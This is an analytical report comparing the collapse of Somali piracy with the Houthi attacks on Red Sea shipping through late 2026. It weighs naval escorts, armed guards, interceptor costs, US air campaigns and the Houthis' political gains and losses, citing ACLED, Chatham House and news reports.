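The International Maritime Bureau's counts show the collapse. "Attacks" include failed attempts, and the third column covers the Indian Ocean and the southern Red Sea.

| Year | Attacks in the Gulf of Aden | Attacks elsewhere | All attacks | Hijackings | Share that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | 92 | 19 | 111 | 42 | 38% |
| 2009 | 117 | 101 | 218 | 47 | 22% |
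| 2010 | 53 | 166 | 219 | 49 | 22% |
| 2011 | 37 | 200 | 237 | 28 | 12% |
| 2012 | 13 | 62 | 75 | 14 | 19% |
| 2013 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 2 | 13% |

(The hijackings from 2008 to 2012 add up to 180. The World Bank counted 179 for a period that began three years earlier, so the two lists don't contain quite the same ships.)

Pirates first became less successful and then attacked far less often. Between 2008 and 2011, the number of attacks more than doubled while the success rate fell by two thirds. In 2012, the success rate rose a little, but the number of attacks dropped by 68 percent. The earlier fall in the success rate is consistent with ships becoming harder to board. The later drop in attacks looks more like investors deciding that piracy was no longer profitable.

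### Navies, guards or politics on land

Naval commanders tend to credit the patrols for the collapse, while security companies tend to credit the guards. Shortland and Varese instead looked for the causes of piracy on land. The columns by area help to separate these explanations.

A corridor protects only the ships inside it. In 2010, the first full year after the corridor was well established, attacks in the Gulf of Aden fell by more than half, but attacks elsewhere rose by almost the same number because the pirates had moved. This is equally good evidence that the patrols worked where they were dense and that they didn't reduce piracy as a whole. De Groot and colleagues found that naval enforcement raised ransoms, which also suggests that patrols made captures harder.

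In 2012 attacks fell by 65 percent in the Gulf of Aden and by 69 percent elsewhere. Guards could have caused the fall in both areas because they travel with the ship, and so could a change on the Somali coast. The navies had also begun to go after captured fishing boats and other mother ships far out to sea, which would have reduced attacks in the open ocean. More patrols in the Gulf of Aden corridor can't explain the fall elsewhere.

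The timing of the decline counts against some of the land-based explanations. In the last three months of 2011, when pirates would normally have returned after the monsoon, the Bureau recorded 31 attacks, down from 90 a year earlier. The EU's raid on the beach came in May 2012 and Somalia's new federal government in the second half of that year, so neither can have started the decline. The change in Bosasso and the clearing of Eyl came too early, since piracy kept growing for two years afterwards. Shortland and Varese's theory explains where pirates anchored better than it explains when they stopped.

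That leaves guards as the most likely main cause of the final drop, though their effect is hard to separate from that of other changes. The new guidance on guards, Britain's change of policy and the latest edition of the protective measures all came within about six months in 2011. Kenya invaded southern Somalia that October, and Puntland was building up its maritime police. Owners who hired guards probably also followed the other advice, so even comparing guarded and unguarded ships would not isolate the effect of the guards. Nobody has the monthly figures for guards on individual ships that would settle the question.

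It may also be impossible to say what share of the decline each measure caused. By the earlier estimates of expedition costs and payouts, investors made money when about 15 percent of expeditions succeeded, but would have lost money if the rate fell below about 4 percent. If patrols, protective measures and guards each stopped 40 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, any two of them would have cut the success rate from 15 percent to 5.4 percent, and investors would have carried on. All three together would have cut it to 3.2 percent. In that case, piracy would have survived if any one of the three had been missing, so the decline could not be divided among them.

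Later events suggest that these measures suppressed piracy without removing its causes. NATO ended its operation in 2016, shipping associations stopped labelling the Indian Ocean high-risk at the start of 2023, and many owners stopped paying for guards. Pirates began capturing ships again in late 2023, within weeks of the first Houthi attacks, when foreign navies had more urgent work in the Red Sea.

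### Escorts against the Houthis

The United States announced Operation Prosperity Guardian on 18 December 2023, a month after the Houthis took the *Galaxy Leader*. Its warships were to protect trade by patrolling the southern Red Sea and shooting down whatever the Houthis launched. Merchant traffic had held up until then but began to fall sharply that same day despite the promised protection, according to ACLED's *A Red Sea hall of mirrors* (2025). ACLED attributes the fall to London insurers, who widened the area they list as high-risk that day, although Maersk had announced a pause three days earlier.

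The EU launched its own mission, Aspides, in February 2024. It has stayed strictly defensive and has never bombed Yemen, as it repeated in late November 2026, according to *EU's Aspides Mission Clarifies Defensive Role in Red Sea* (2026) on the Yemeni news site المنتصف نت. Its warships escort merchant ships that ask for protection and monitor others from a distance. By November 2026 they had protected more than 800 ships and monitored more than 2,000, with what the EU calls a 100 percent success rate, according to The Brussels Times' *Rising maritime threats push EU into bold new naval operations* (2026).

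Most of the 800 ships that Aspides protected would probably have passed safely without it. About 35,000 large cargo ships went through the Bab el-Mandeb in the same period, so Aspides protected about 2 percent of them. Most of the protected voyages also took place when the Houthis were rarely attacking ships. If 300 of those voyages were in 2024 and faced that year's average risk, the Houthis would have attacked only two to four of the ships if they had sailed without an escort. Aspides did shoot down drones and missiles, so its presence must have helped in some cases.

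India Seatrade News' *Red Sea shipping rebounds 60% as Houthi attacks decline* reports that in mid-2025 the mission's commander, Rear Admiral Vasileios Gryparis, attributed the partial recovery of traffic to fewer Houthi attacks and the American truce. His ships had closely protected more than 450 vessels by then. Gryparis put the chance of a safe voyage above 99 percent for a ship with no Israeli link. He was right, but by ACLED's higher count the average ship's chance had already been nearly that high in 2024, when most container lines stayed away.

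Aspides has never had enough warships to protect most of the traffic. If four out of six are available at any time, while the others refuel or undergo repairs, and each can make three trips a week through the dangerous stretch, they could make 12 trips a week in total. Escorting one merchant ship per trip, they could protect 12 a week, or 4 percent of the traffic in late August 2026. In convoys of five, they could protect 60, or about 20 percent. But merchant ships have to wait for convoys, and a container line that waits two days loses part of what it saves by using the canal.

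### What the interceptors cost

The Standard Missile-2 (SM-2), the most common missile that American destroyers fire at incoming drones and missiles, costs about $2 million, and the longer-range SM-6 costs about twice as much. Houthi attack drones cost an estimated $2,000 for the simplest and $20,000 to $50,000 for long-range ones of Iranian design. An SM-2 costs 40 to 100 times as much as a long-range drone and up to 1,000 times as much as a simple one. Many people have concluded from this that the Houthis were bound to win.

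The Navy said in January 2025 that its ships had fired about 120 SM-2s, 80 SM-6s and 20 other missiles in 15 months of fighting, as well as 160 gun shells. At the prices above, the SM-2s and SM-6s cost about $560 million. An interceptor's price should be compared with the damage it prevents, which has little to do with how cheap the drone is.

An interceptor that always works is worth firing when its cost, *C*, is less than *q* times *L*, where *q* is the probability that the attack would hit and *L* is the cost of a hit. A destroyer costs about $2 billion and carries about 300 people. If a hit did damage equal to a tenth of the ship's value, *L* would be $200 million, and a $2 million missile would be worth firing at anything with more than a 1 percent chance of hitting. For a $100 million merchant ship, the same assumption makes *L* $10 million, so the chance of a hit would have to exceed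 20 percent. This ignores the crew and the cargo, but it shows that an expensive missile fired to protect one cheap ship can cost more than the damage it is expected to prevent.

But the operation's purpose was to keep the lane in use, and by that measure the missiles cost little. The owner in the earlier example saves up to $320,000 by using Suez when there is no war-risk premium. At that saving, about 1,750 voyages would have paid for the $560 million of missiles. In 2024 the strait had at least 1,300 fewer voyages a month than before the attacks, or nearly 20,000 fewer over 15 months. Restoring even a tenth of them would have covered the cost of the missiles at the same saving per voyage. The operation disappointed because it didn't bring the owners back, and cheaper interceptors wouldn't have changed that.

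The price ratio also leaves out how much money each side has. The United States can afford $560 million more easily than the Houthis can afford a few hundred long-range missiles, which cost far more than drones. The United States is limited more by its supply of missiles than by money. American factories were making about 125 SM-6s a year, so the 80 that the Navy fired were about half of what they produced in those 15 months, and the Navy wants the same missiles in case of a war with China. The Navy began to use guns and cheap guided rockets against drones where it could. The Houthis also have supply problems, since they need Iranian parts.

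So the ratio matters mostly in a long war when both sides are running out of resources. In a short war, it matters more whether any attacks get through and how shipowners respond to those that do.

### Why a shield stopped skiffs better than missiles

Imperfect protection could still ruin pirates, because they got nothing if they failed at any point between chasing a ship and collecting the ransom. Authorities could even reverse a capture, as Puntland's police did with the *Honour 25*. The Houthis, by contrast, didn't need to keep the ship, and no one could undo a missile hit. Even a missile that fell into the sea nearby frightened other owners.

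A navy also has much less time to react to a missile than to a pirate skiff. A ballistic missile fired from 100 kilometres away travels at about one kilometre a second and arrives in under two minutes. A typical cruise missile takes around seven minutes to cover the same distance. A slow drone takes about half an hour, roughly as long as a skiff chasing a ship, so a helicopter or fighter can shoot the drone down. Only a warship already nearby and carrying the right missiles can help against a ballistic missile.

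Distance also protected the Houthis from armed guards on ships. Guards can threaten to kill the men in a skiff, and pirates who came for money often had good reason to turn back. But guards on a tanker can't reach a missile crew in the Yemeni hills. When men in small boats attacked the *Magic Seas* in July 2025, the ship's armed team returned fire. The Houthis then attacked with unmanned boats and missiles, and the ship sank.

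The last difference is how many failures shipowners will accept. Owners kept sending ships past Somalia while pirates were taking nearly 50 a year, because crews usually came home and insurers paid. A missile defence has to work nearly every time to keep owners sending ships, because one sinking can undo a year of successful interceptions. ACLED calls these rare successful attacks "golden shots". Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, likewise argues in *The Houthi Red Sea blockade* (2026) that the Houthis need only create uncertainty, which sporadic attacks can do. Both are right about 2024, but container lines went back to the Red Sea in 2026 while the attacks continued. Golden shots seem to deter owners much less when they think they are not the target.

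### Two air campaigns

Shielding ships leaves the launchers intact, so the United States and Britain also attacked the launchers. On 3 January 2024, twelve governments warned the Houthis to stop. On 9 January the Houthis carried out their first large attack on American warships, and the bombing began on 12 January.

The first campaign, Poseidon Archer, officially aimed only to "degrade" the Houthis' ability to attack ships. In its first phase, American aircraft mostly hit mobile launchers just before they fired, so the strikes were in effect another way of defending ships. Within a week of the campaign's start, President Biden admitted that the strikes weren't stopping the Houthis and said the strikes would continue.

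President Trump began the second campaign, Rough Rider, on 15 March 2025. Its aims were to stop attacks in the Red Sea, especially on American ships, to restore deterrence and to warn Iran. ACLED infers from the choice of targets that the campaign was also meant to kill Houthi leaders, destroy the group's long-range weapons and help the Yemeni government's troops at the front.

| | Poseidon Archer | Rough Rider |
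| --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Just over a year from 12 January 2024 | 51 days, to 6 May 2025 |
| Air strike events | 313 | 461 |
| Events per day | Fewer than 1 | 9 |
| Reported deaths | 35 | 515 |
| Deaths per event | 0.1 | 1.1 |

These ACLED figures total 774 air strike events and 550 deaths. Rough Rider was about ten times as intense as the first campaign, and each strike was about ten times as deadly. ACLED attributes the deadlier strikes to looser rules of engagement and to attacks on homes, vehicles and gatherings where US forces hoped to find leaders. At least 30 strikes targeted leaders but reportedly killed only middle-ranking officers. In April, US forces hit Ras Isa, the main port for fuel imports into Houthi territory, to deprive the group of fuel and revenue.

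Rough Rider cost about $1 billion in its first two weeks, according to a New York Times estimate that ACLED cites. The Houthis never hit an American warship, but they shot down seven Reaper drones, worth about $30 million each, in roughly six weeks. An American aircraft carrier lost two fighter jets in accidents during the campaign, and an American cruiser had shot down another by mistake in December 2024. Two US Navy commandos drowned in January 2024 while boarding a boat that carried Iranian missile parts to Yemen.

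### Did the strikes reduce the attacks?

There is a good case that the American and British air strikes weakened the Houthis and made them more cautious. Attacks on merchant ships fell from 150 in 2024 to seven in 2025, after a year in which the strikes had destroyed launchers, radars and stores. ACLED thinks these losses probably led the Houthis to save their remaining weapons, and Chatham House writes that the strikes also damaged launch sites and smuggling routes. Twice in the spring of 2025, the Houthis announced new bans on Israeli shipping but didn't enforce them at the time. They stopped attacking American ships after Operation Rough Rider and still left them alone in 2026, when the Houthis were at war with Saudi Arabia and Iran was at war with the United States. According to CFR, they reportedly met American officials in September 2026 and repeated their promise not to attack American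 ships. They would have had little reason for this restraint if the bombing had done them no harm.

The order of events is a problem for this argument.

| Date | What others did | Houthi attacks on merchant ships |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January to March 2024 | The US and Britain bomb launchers, radars and bunkers | Continue, with a new weekly high in February |
| Late May 2024 | The US resumes bombing after five weeks, and Yemen's government restricts banks in Houthi areas | Highest weekly number of the campaign, then record months in June and July |
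| July 2024 | Saudi Arabia brokers an agreement that lifts the restrictions | Two-week pause, sharp fall from September, none by December |
| 15 March 2025 | Rough Rider begins | None before or during the campaign |
| 6 May 2025 | The US and the Houthis agree to a truce | None until the two sinkings in July |

Houthi attacks on ships increased when the bombing became heavier in May 2024, and fell after a financial agreement. They had stopped altogether three months before Operation Rough Rider began, so that campaign can't have caused the pause. The Houthis were still firing at Israel, so they hadn't run out of weapons.

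This reply isn't conclusive either. The banking restrictions and the heavier bombing came in the same weeks, so nobody can tell which provoked the surge. The Houthis also kept firing at American warships after attacks on merchant ships had declined, so the American presence may have helped merchant ships by drawing fire. And the Houthis may have found even the July agreement more attractive because they were tired of being bombed.

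It is hard to infer the Houthis' intentions from the number of attacks. In August 2024, while attacks were declining, the Houthis set fire to the Greek tanker *Sounion* as their negotiators were talking to Saudi Arabia. An Omani security expert told ACLED that hardliners had organized the attack to disrupt the talks. If that is right, some Houthi attacks were part of an internal dispute, and neither bombing nor agreements would have affected them predictably.

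The strikes probably reduced the number of attacks somewhat and gained American ships an exemption that has lasted, but they didn't make the lane safe for other ships. The *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C* sank two months after the most intense bombing of the conflict, and sinking them took only a handful of weapons. Even destroying nine tenths of an arsenal doesn't help much if the remaining tenth is enough to frighten shipowners.

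The agreements had limits too. The July 2024 agreement was about banks, and the May 2025 truce covered American ships but left Israeli-linked ones open to attack. A government that makes a deal for its own ships has less reason to help protect everyone else's. Chatham House warned in July 2026 that countries might each negotiate passage with the Houthis and Iran, which would reward coercion and weaken the joint naval missions. The United States had already done something similar.

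### The response to the blockade of 2026

When the Houthis declared their embargo on Saudi Arabia in July 2026, the United States, which has the strongest navy, stayed out. American forces were busy with Iran and had just finished their twelfth straight night of strikes there, according to MarineLink's *Houthis Claim Attack on Saudi Tankers in Red Sea* (2026). The White House said it was prepared to bomb the Houthis again if they attacked American ships, and the Houthis did not attack any.

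Chatham House suggested escorts, convoys and recommended safe routes, and pointed to the 40-country coalition that Britain and France had proposed for Hormuz in April. Few such warships reached the Red Sea. Aspides had six in late September (Valera, 2026, *EU's Kallas says Red Sea mission needs more than 10 warships*). The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said that planners had wanted at least ten when the mission started and that the situation was now worse. On 19 September, she asked all 27 member states for more ships and aircraft. By 12 October, they had pledged two more warships (Euronews, 2026, *EU struggles to ramp up Red Sea mission as Houthis escalate attacks*).

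About 40 percent of Italy's foreign trade goes through Suez, according to Italian shipowners, and in September the government began to prepare a naval mission for Italian ships. Defence minister Guido Crosetto complained that only Italy and Greece were really contributing, according to MarineLink's *Italian Defense Minister Calls for Stronger Naval Protection in the Red Sea* (2026). On 2 October he welcomed the new pledges but called them insufficient, according to Al-Monitor's *Italy says EU naval mission in Red Sea still insufficient* (2026).

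Every country that trades through the strait benefits from a safe lane, whoever pays for the warships, so each has a reason to leave the job to others. An escort reserved for Italian ships avoids that problem, because Italy gets what it pays for, but it leaves fewer Italian warships to protect everyone else. Selective passage gives countries even less reason to contribute, since a government whose ships are not on the Houthis' list gains little by sending a frigate and may lose its exemption.

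Saudi Arabia mostly attacked the Houthis on land, and increased its air strikes as they advanced along the coast. The campaign hasn't stopped the Houthis, who have attacked Saudi airports, ports and energy facilities and claim to have shot down a Saudi F-15. Seven years of Saudi bombing before the 2022 truce had not defeated them either.

Saudi Arabia also signed the Mecca Joint Defense Agreement with Pakistan and Turkey on 7 August, which treats an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all three. They first invoked it on 5 October, after repeated Houthi strikes on Saudi infrastructure, and agreed on measures that seemed to include quickly sending Pakistani and Turkish troops, according to Ya Libnan's *Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Turkey trigger the Mecca defense pact* (2026).

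Pakistan announced on 29 November, eight weeks later, that it would send troops, but gave no number, date or task. They are to serve inside Saudi Arabia under existing defence arrangements, according to ABC News' *Pakistan to send troops to Saudi Arabia to bolster defenses* (2026). They may help protect ports and pipelines, and the pact might deter the Houthis from attacking Saudi cities. The announcement does not provide for escorting tankers or fighting in Yemen. Pakistan has stressed that the pact is defensive, and it is trying to mediate between the United States and Iran, so it has good reasons to avoid a wider war.

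On the day of the Pakistani announcement, the Saudi-led coalition told civilians to leave Ras Isa, the fuel port that American aircraft had bombed in 2025. Houthi television then reported a Saudi attack on the port. The coalition spoke of a "military response" but did not confirm the target, according to The Straits Times' *Houthis threaten Saudi Red Sea ports* (2026). The coalition had struck the port of Hodeidah earlier in the month, and the Houthis responded both times by threatening Saudi ports.

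The Houthis depend on customs duties and imported fuel, so attacks on ports put pressure on them that sinking their boats would not. The same ports bring in food and aid for millions of people who have no say in what the Houthis do. The Houthis have accepted hardship for these people for years and may go on accepting it. The ceasefire offer of 30 November came the day after the strike on Ras Isa, so the strike may have worked. But the Houthis were also winning on land at the time, close to Aden, and had their own reasons to negotiate while their position was strong.

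## What the Houthis gained politically and what it cost them

By mid-2024 the Houthis had driven more than half the traffic out of the Bab el-Mandeb, and Egypt was losing billions of dollars in canal tolls. Political leverage here means getting a concession that a government would not otherwise have made. The rerouting and lost tolls are disruption, not leverage. Disruption can be very expensive, but the people who pay for it may have nothing to concede, as in Egypt's case. Rallies and news coverage are publicity, which may help a movement at home without changing what any other government does.

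In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which uses a threat to stop someone from acting, from compellence, which uses a threat or actual harm to make someone act. Schelling thought compellence was usually harder, because a government that gives way has to change course in public and has to believe that the harm will then stop. A government that gives way to a deterrent threat does nothing, and can claim that it never meant to act.

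Suppose giving in would harm a government by an amount *K*, continued attacks would harm it by *H*, and it thinks the attacks will stop with probability *p* if it gives in. It should give in only if *p* times *H* is greater than *K*. *H* includes only the harm this government cares about, so a Danish container line's detour around Africa puts little pressure on Israel.

A case should count as leverage only if the Houthis stated a demand, someone granted at least part of it, and there is evidence that attacks or threats were the reason. Of the five cases worth testing, only the first clearly meets all three conditions.

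| Case | Houthi demand | What the other side did | Evidence that attacks or threats caused it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banks, July 2024 | Withdraw measures against banks in Sanaa | Yemen's government withdrew them | Good |
| US truce, May 2025 | Stop the bombing | The US stopped | Fair |
| US role in the Saudi war, September 2026 | Stay out | The US refused to bomb but sent intelligence | Weak |
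| Gaza ceasefire, October 2025 | End Israel's campaign | Israel agreed to a ceasefire with Hamas | None |
| The "siege" of Yemen, 2026 | Lift it and leave Yemen | Nothing by early December | None needed |

### The banks, July 2024

In the spring of 2024 Yemen's recognized government ordered banks in Sanaa to move to Aden, where it runs a central bank. The banks ignored the deadline. On 7 July the Houthi leader, Abdul Malik al-Houthi, blamed Saudi Arabia and threatened to retaliate in kind: "Riyadh airport with Sana'a airport, banks with banks". Barran Press' *Yemeni Defense Minister Scoffs at Houthi Threats Against Saudi Arabia* quotes him and reports that the minister called such threats "empty bubbles".

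The central bank revoked the licences of six banks at about the same time, and the banks stood to lose their access to SWIFT. Security Council Report (2024), which follows the Council's work, dates the revocation to 7 July, and the Sana'a Center, a Yemeni think tank, dates it to 8 July.

Two weeks later the government gave up. On 22 July both sides told the UN envoy, Hans Grundberg, that they would cancel all their recent measures against banks and take no similar ones, according to the *Statement by the Office of the UN Special Envoy for Yemen*. They also agreed on three flights a day between Sanaa and Jordan, and on flights to Cairo and India. The governor of the central bank resigned in protest because he thought the deal would strengthen the Houthis' hold on banking, Al Bawaba reported.

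The Sana'a Center observed that Riyadh had seemed content to stay out of this dispute but moved quickly once the Houthis threatened its own interests. This is fairly strong evidence that the threat caused Riyadh to act. The United Nations was also pressing the government. The Lokmat Times reported that Grundberg had written to the government in the week of the speech, and South24, a Yemeni outlet, reported that Saudi and UN pressure together led it to freeze the measures until the end of August. Grundberg had asked only for a delay, but the government later cancelled the measures altogether.

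Giving in did Saudi Arabia little harm, and far less than missiles on Riyadh's airport would have done. It had to pressure an ally that depends on its money, and the embarrassment fell on the ally.

It is less clear that attacks on ships contributed. Al-Houthi had threatened targets on Saudi soil, which his forces had often hit before the 2022 truce. The surge in ship attacks that June and July may have convinced the Saudi government that the Houthis were ready to escalate, but most of those ships had no connection to Saudi Arabia. The Houthis probably owed their clearest political success more to their ability to bomb Saudi Arabia than to their position beside a shipping lane.

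The gain did not last long either. In 2025 the American designation of the Houthis as terrorists disrupted the same banks' foreign business, and several of them planned to move to Aden after all.

### The truce with the United States

On 6 May 2025 President Trump told reporters that the Houthis "have capitulated". Oman, which had mediated, published the terms a few hours later. Neither side would attack the other, and the truce covered American ships in the Red Sea and the strait. The Houthis immediately said they would keep attacking Israel, and two days later al-Houthi denied that they had surrendered.

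The truce ended the American bombing, as the Houthis wanted. The United States had started that campaign only seven weeks earlier, when the Houthis had stopped their attacks, so the truce mostly restored the situation between the two as it was in early March.

Trump had announced the campaign in the name of free navigation, but he gave up that aim and settled for the safety of American ships. This left the Houthis free to attack others, as they did in July with the *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C*. The Houthis can take some credit for the narrower aim, because they survived, shot down expensive drones and kept firing at Israel while the campaign's cost rose and members of both parties in Congress asked questions. Trump remarked that they "took tremendous punishment". Still, nobody outside the administration knows whether he would have stopped in May anyway, and ACLED later judged that the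 truce had produced no clear winner.

A safe base large enough to withstand 51 days of bombing helped the Houthis. Attacks on merchant ships can have played little part, since the Houthis carried out none during the campaign.

CFR writes that the truce collapsed after two months. CFR may be referring to the July sinkings, but the truce didn't protect those ships, which were not American. The Houthis did threaten American warships when the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but in September 2026 they were still telling American officials that they would keep the truce.

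### Keeping the United States out of the Saudi war

On 10 September 2026, as Mokha fell, Saudi crown prince Mohammed bin Salman called Trump twice and in the second call urged him to bomb the Houthis. Trump declined, according to Ravid (2026), in *Saudi crown prince urged Trump to strike Houthis amid Red Sea threat*. Two months earlier, the Saudis had said they could manage alone.

Three days after the calls, American diplomats met a Houthi delegation at the US embassy in Muscat, Oman. The Houthis said they had no intention of attacking American ships. One Yemeni source told Reuters that the promise also covered Israeli ships and every other commercial vessel except Saudi ones, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Held Secret Talks With Houthis After Red Sea Offensive, Reuters Reports* (2026). A regional source gave Ravid a similar account in *U.S. diplomats meet with Houthis as Red Sea crisis intensifies*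 (2026). If both sources are right, the Houthis privately dropped their June ban on Israeli-linked ships.

Trump said the Houthis had phoned to ask the United States to stay out of the war, a demand that Washington only partly met. ABC News' *Trump administration has no plans to strike Houthis for now* (2026) reported that the United States was offering Saudi Arabia intelligence and help with targeting. About 200 American military personnel were already in the kingdom in a supporting role.

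The evidence that the Houthis caused Trump's refusal is weak. He refused the Saudi request before the Muscat meeting, so the assurance given there can't explain his decision. American officials had told the Saudis that he wanted his forces to concentrate on Iran and Hormuz, which would be reason enough. The cost of the 2025 campaign may also have put him off, and staying out would have been harder if the Houthis had been hitting American ships. But successful deterrence is hard to detect, because nobody can observe the air strikes that Trump would otherwise have ordered. The Houthis may equally have been deterred themselves, since the White House had threatened to bomb them if they touched an American ship.

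The Houthis gained some standing. Their delegation included Mohammad Abdulsalam, who is under US sanctions, and met diplomats from a country that lists the whole movement as a terrorist group. This is far from recognition, but Yemen's recognized government must have disliked it.

### The Gaza ceasefire of October 2025

The Houthis said from the start that they would attack until Israel ended its campaign in Gaza. They stopped after Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire on 10 October 2025. There is no evidence beyond this timing that the attacks helped bring about the ceasefire.

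By October the Houthis had attacked merchant ships only seven times that year. In 2024, when attacks were frequent, Israel kept fighting. ACLED also found that the main surges in attacks did not follow events in Gaza. One came after the United States listed the Houthis as terrorists in January 2024, and another after the banking measures that May. Some announced escalations never happened. In May 2024 the Houthis promised to extend their attacks to the Mediterranean, but researchers have confirmed none there.

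Israel bore a small part of the harm. Only 17 percent of the ships attacked had publicly known links to Israel, the United States or Britain, while 27 percent had links to Greece. Israel's Red Sea port, Eilat, halted operations in July 2025, but most Israeli trade goes through the Mediterranean.

The Houthis also tried to cut Israel's air links. Traffic at Ben Gurion airport was about 30 percent lower in October 2023 than a year before, but airlines had begun cancelling flights before the first Houthi attack. Flights started to recover in December 2024, while the Houthis were firing at Israel almost daily. A missile that hit the airport on 4 May 2025 had more effect than those months of failed attacks, leading several airlines to suspend their services. Even that cost Israel little compared with what its government was already paying to fight in Gaza.

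The best-documented response of the United States and Britain to the shipping crisis was to bomb Yemen. The crisis may have made governments push harder for a ceasefire, but that claim needs evidence, such as an official's account or a change of policy soon after an attack.

### The demand to lift the siege

In 2026 the Houthis picked an opponent they could hurt much more, Saudi Arabia. The Houthi politician Mohammed al-Bukhaiti told Algohbary that the escalation would end only when the Saudis stopped their "aggression", lifted the blockade completely and withdrew from Yemen. He also complained that they had not carried out earlier understandings on public salaries and oil revenue.

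The embargo's first effects were the opposite of what the Houthis wanted. Yemen's recognized government announced that it would resume oil exports and pay salaries from the proceeds itself, without the arrangement they had sought. *Saudi coordination, empowerment of Yemeni government to reshape balance of power* (Habtoor, 2026) reports that by September analysts were describing a Saudi move from containment to firmer deterrence. The embargo also endangered the additional fuel shipments through Hodeidah and the few commercial flights through Sanaa that the Houthis had gained since the 2022 truce.

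There has been one report of Saudi Arabia yielding to the Houthis. In September, the Lebanese newspaper Al Akhbar wrote that Riyadh wanted a two-week ceasefire and talks that would begin with the Houthis' humanitarian demands, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi Arabia reportedly seeking two-week ceasefire, talks with Houthis*. Al Akhbar is affiliated with Hezbollah, an ally of the Houthis, so this is weak evidence.

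The Houthis' seven-point offer has not brought a concession either. Mahdi al-Mashat, who heads their Supreme Political Council, complained that Riyadh was not engaging with it. The Levant Files' *Houthis Reveal Seven-Point Peace Proposal to Saudi Arabia Through Oman* (2026) dates his speech to 29 November, a day earlier than Hürriyet Daily News does. Al-Mashat did not say when Oman had passed on the terms, so the offer may be older than the strike on Ras Isa. This makes it weaker evidence that the strike worked than the announcement's timing suggests.

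For Saudi Arabia, *K* is much larger here than it was with the banks. Accepting the terms could strengthen an enemy whose troops are close to Aden, and the Houthis could make new demands later. One of the seven points treats any violation as a breach of the whole agreement. This may be meant to reassure Riyadh, but it would also make it easy for either side to withdraw.

If Saudi Arabia does give in, the embargo will be one cause, along with the Houthi advance on land and the missiles fired at Saudi cities and oil facilities.

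### Leaders, sanctions and lost aid

The Houthis were fighting on several fronts, so their losses may not all have come from the campaign against ships. Their heaviest loss of leaders came when Israel, which they had been attacking directly, killed the Houthi prime minister and most of the cabinet in an air strike on 28 August 2025. The Maritime Executive's *Houthis Announce End of Red Sea Shipping Attacks* (2025) says the same strike killed the chief of staff, Mohammed al-Ghamari, and describes him as the man generally credited with designing the shipping campaign. Al-Houthi survived, and the movement started a larger war within a year.

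American strikes are easier to connect with shipping. A Pentagon review found that they killed 153 civilians in Yemen in 2025, according to Euronews' *Around 153 civilians in Yemen were killed by US strikes in 2025* (2026). ACLED's figure of 515 deaths for the same campaign includes fighters.

The Houthis' worst political loss may have been a peace plan. In December 2023, a month into the attacks, the United Nations announced a roadmap for ending Yemen's war, and Saudi-Houthi talks continued through 2024. ACLED judged that Trump's January 2025 order to list the Houthis as a foreign terrorist organization made the plan unworkable, because Saudi Arabia could no longer carry out its part. The Houthis had just stopped their attacks and freed the crew of the *Galaxy Leader*. By Schelling's reasoning, this was a poor time to punish them, because a group that is punished after it stops has less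 reason to stop next time.

In November 2025 The Maritime Executive wrote that peace might bring the Houthis economic rewards from Saudi Arabia, including back pay for government employees in their territory. Eight months later the Houthis were using missiles to demand much the same money.

Lost aid is harder to blame on the ship attacks. The World Food Programme paused general food distribution in Houthi areas in December 2023 because it was short of funds and could not agree with the Houthis on who should get the food. In February 2025 the UN suspended work in Saada, the Houthis' home province, after the Houthis detained more UN staff. The American designation made work harder for aid groups, which have to deal with the Houthis to reach people in the areas they control.

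The Houthis' losses in 2026 are still growing. In early November, Yemen's army claimed 875 strikes on Houthi targets and 130 fighters "neutralized", according to Arab News' *Yemen army claims 875 strikes on Houthi targets, says 130 fighters neutralized* (2026). These figures come from the Houthis' enemy, and the Houthis have also gained Perim and much of the coast in the same war. Ordinary Yemenis, who had no vote on the war, suffer much of the harm.

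### Rallies, recruits and private opinion

The campaign may have helped the Houthis most at home. The Palestinian cause is very popular in Yemen. By June 2025 ACLED had recorded more than twice as many Houthi-sponsored rallies for Palestine as all other demonstrations in the country since 2015. It also found that the crisis had increased recruitment, and cited an estimate of about 350,000 fighters. (News coverage in September 2026 spoke of tens of thousands, so the estimates probably don't count the same people.)

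There is no reliable poll of support for the Houthis, and government-organized rallies show that they can gather a crowd, which isn't quite the same as support. The Houthis also conscript people, and they used the American and Israeli air strikes as a pretext to silence critics. Algohbary interviewed two men living under Houthi rule in 2026 who disagreed. An IT engineer welcomed the embargo because inspections and delays on ships bound for Yemen raise prices. A civil engineer, who would speak only anonymously, also wanted Sanaa's airport open but feared another war.

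### Whose leverage is it?

If the Houthis take orders from Tehran, any concession they win belongs at least partly to Iran. There is some evidence that they do. Iran's supreme leader called for an embargo on Israel in early November 2023, and the Houthis announced their attacks on ships on 14 November. In December 2025, ACLED reported that Iran was sending more weapons and expertise and expected the Houthis to intervene on its behalf if needed.

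The strongest evidence that Iran directs the Houthis comes from July 2026. Iran had been pressing them to close the Bab el-Mandeb if the United States kept bombing Iranian power infrastructure, according to MarineLink's *Houthis Announce Naval Blocked on Saudi Arabia* (2026). Iran also reportedly flew Revolutionary Guard personnel and missile equipment to Yemen shortly before the Houthi embargo on Saudi Arabia, though Iran and the Houthis deny this. The embargo targeted the ports Saudi Arabia was using to get around Hormuz, which suited Iran well.

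The Houthis' restraint before July suggests that Iran does not control them. When the Iran war began, they fired at Israel but did not carry out their threat to attack ships. In April an adviser to Iran's supreme leader wrote that Iran's allies viewed the Bab el-Mandeb "as it does Hormuz". The Houthis still attacked no ships for another three months, even after they reimposed their ban on Israeli vessels in June. If Iran controlled them, it would probably not have waited so long while American aircraft were bombing it.

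When the Houthis did act, they were responding to a local event. According to New Lines Magazine's *Yemen's Airspace Crisis Threatens a Return to Full-Scale Civil War*, Sanaa's runway was bombed on 13 July while the plane carrying their officials circled overhead. The Houthis then attacked Saudi ships and spared American ones. They declared the embargo on a day when Tehran was considering a proposed ten-day ceasefire with the United States. An analyst interviewed by DW concluded that the Houthis were using the wider war to revive their own disputes with Riyadh.

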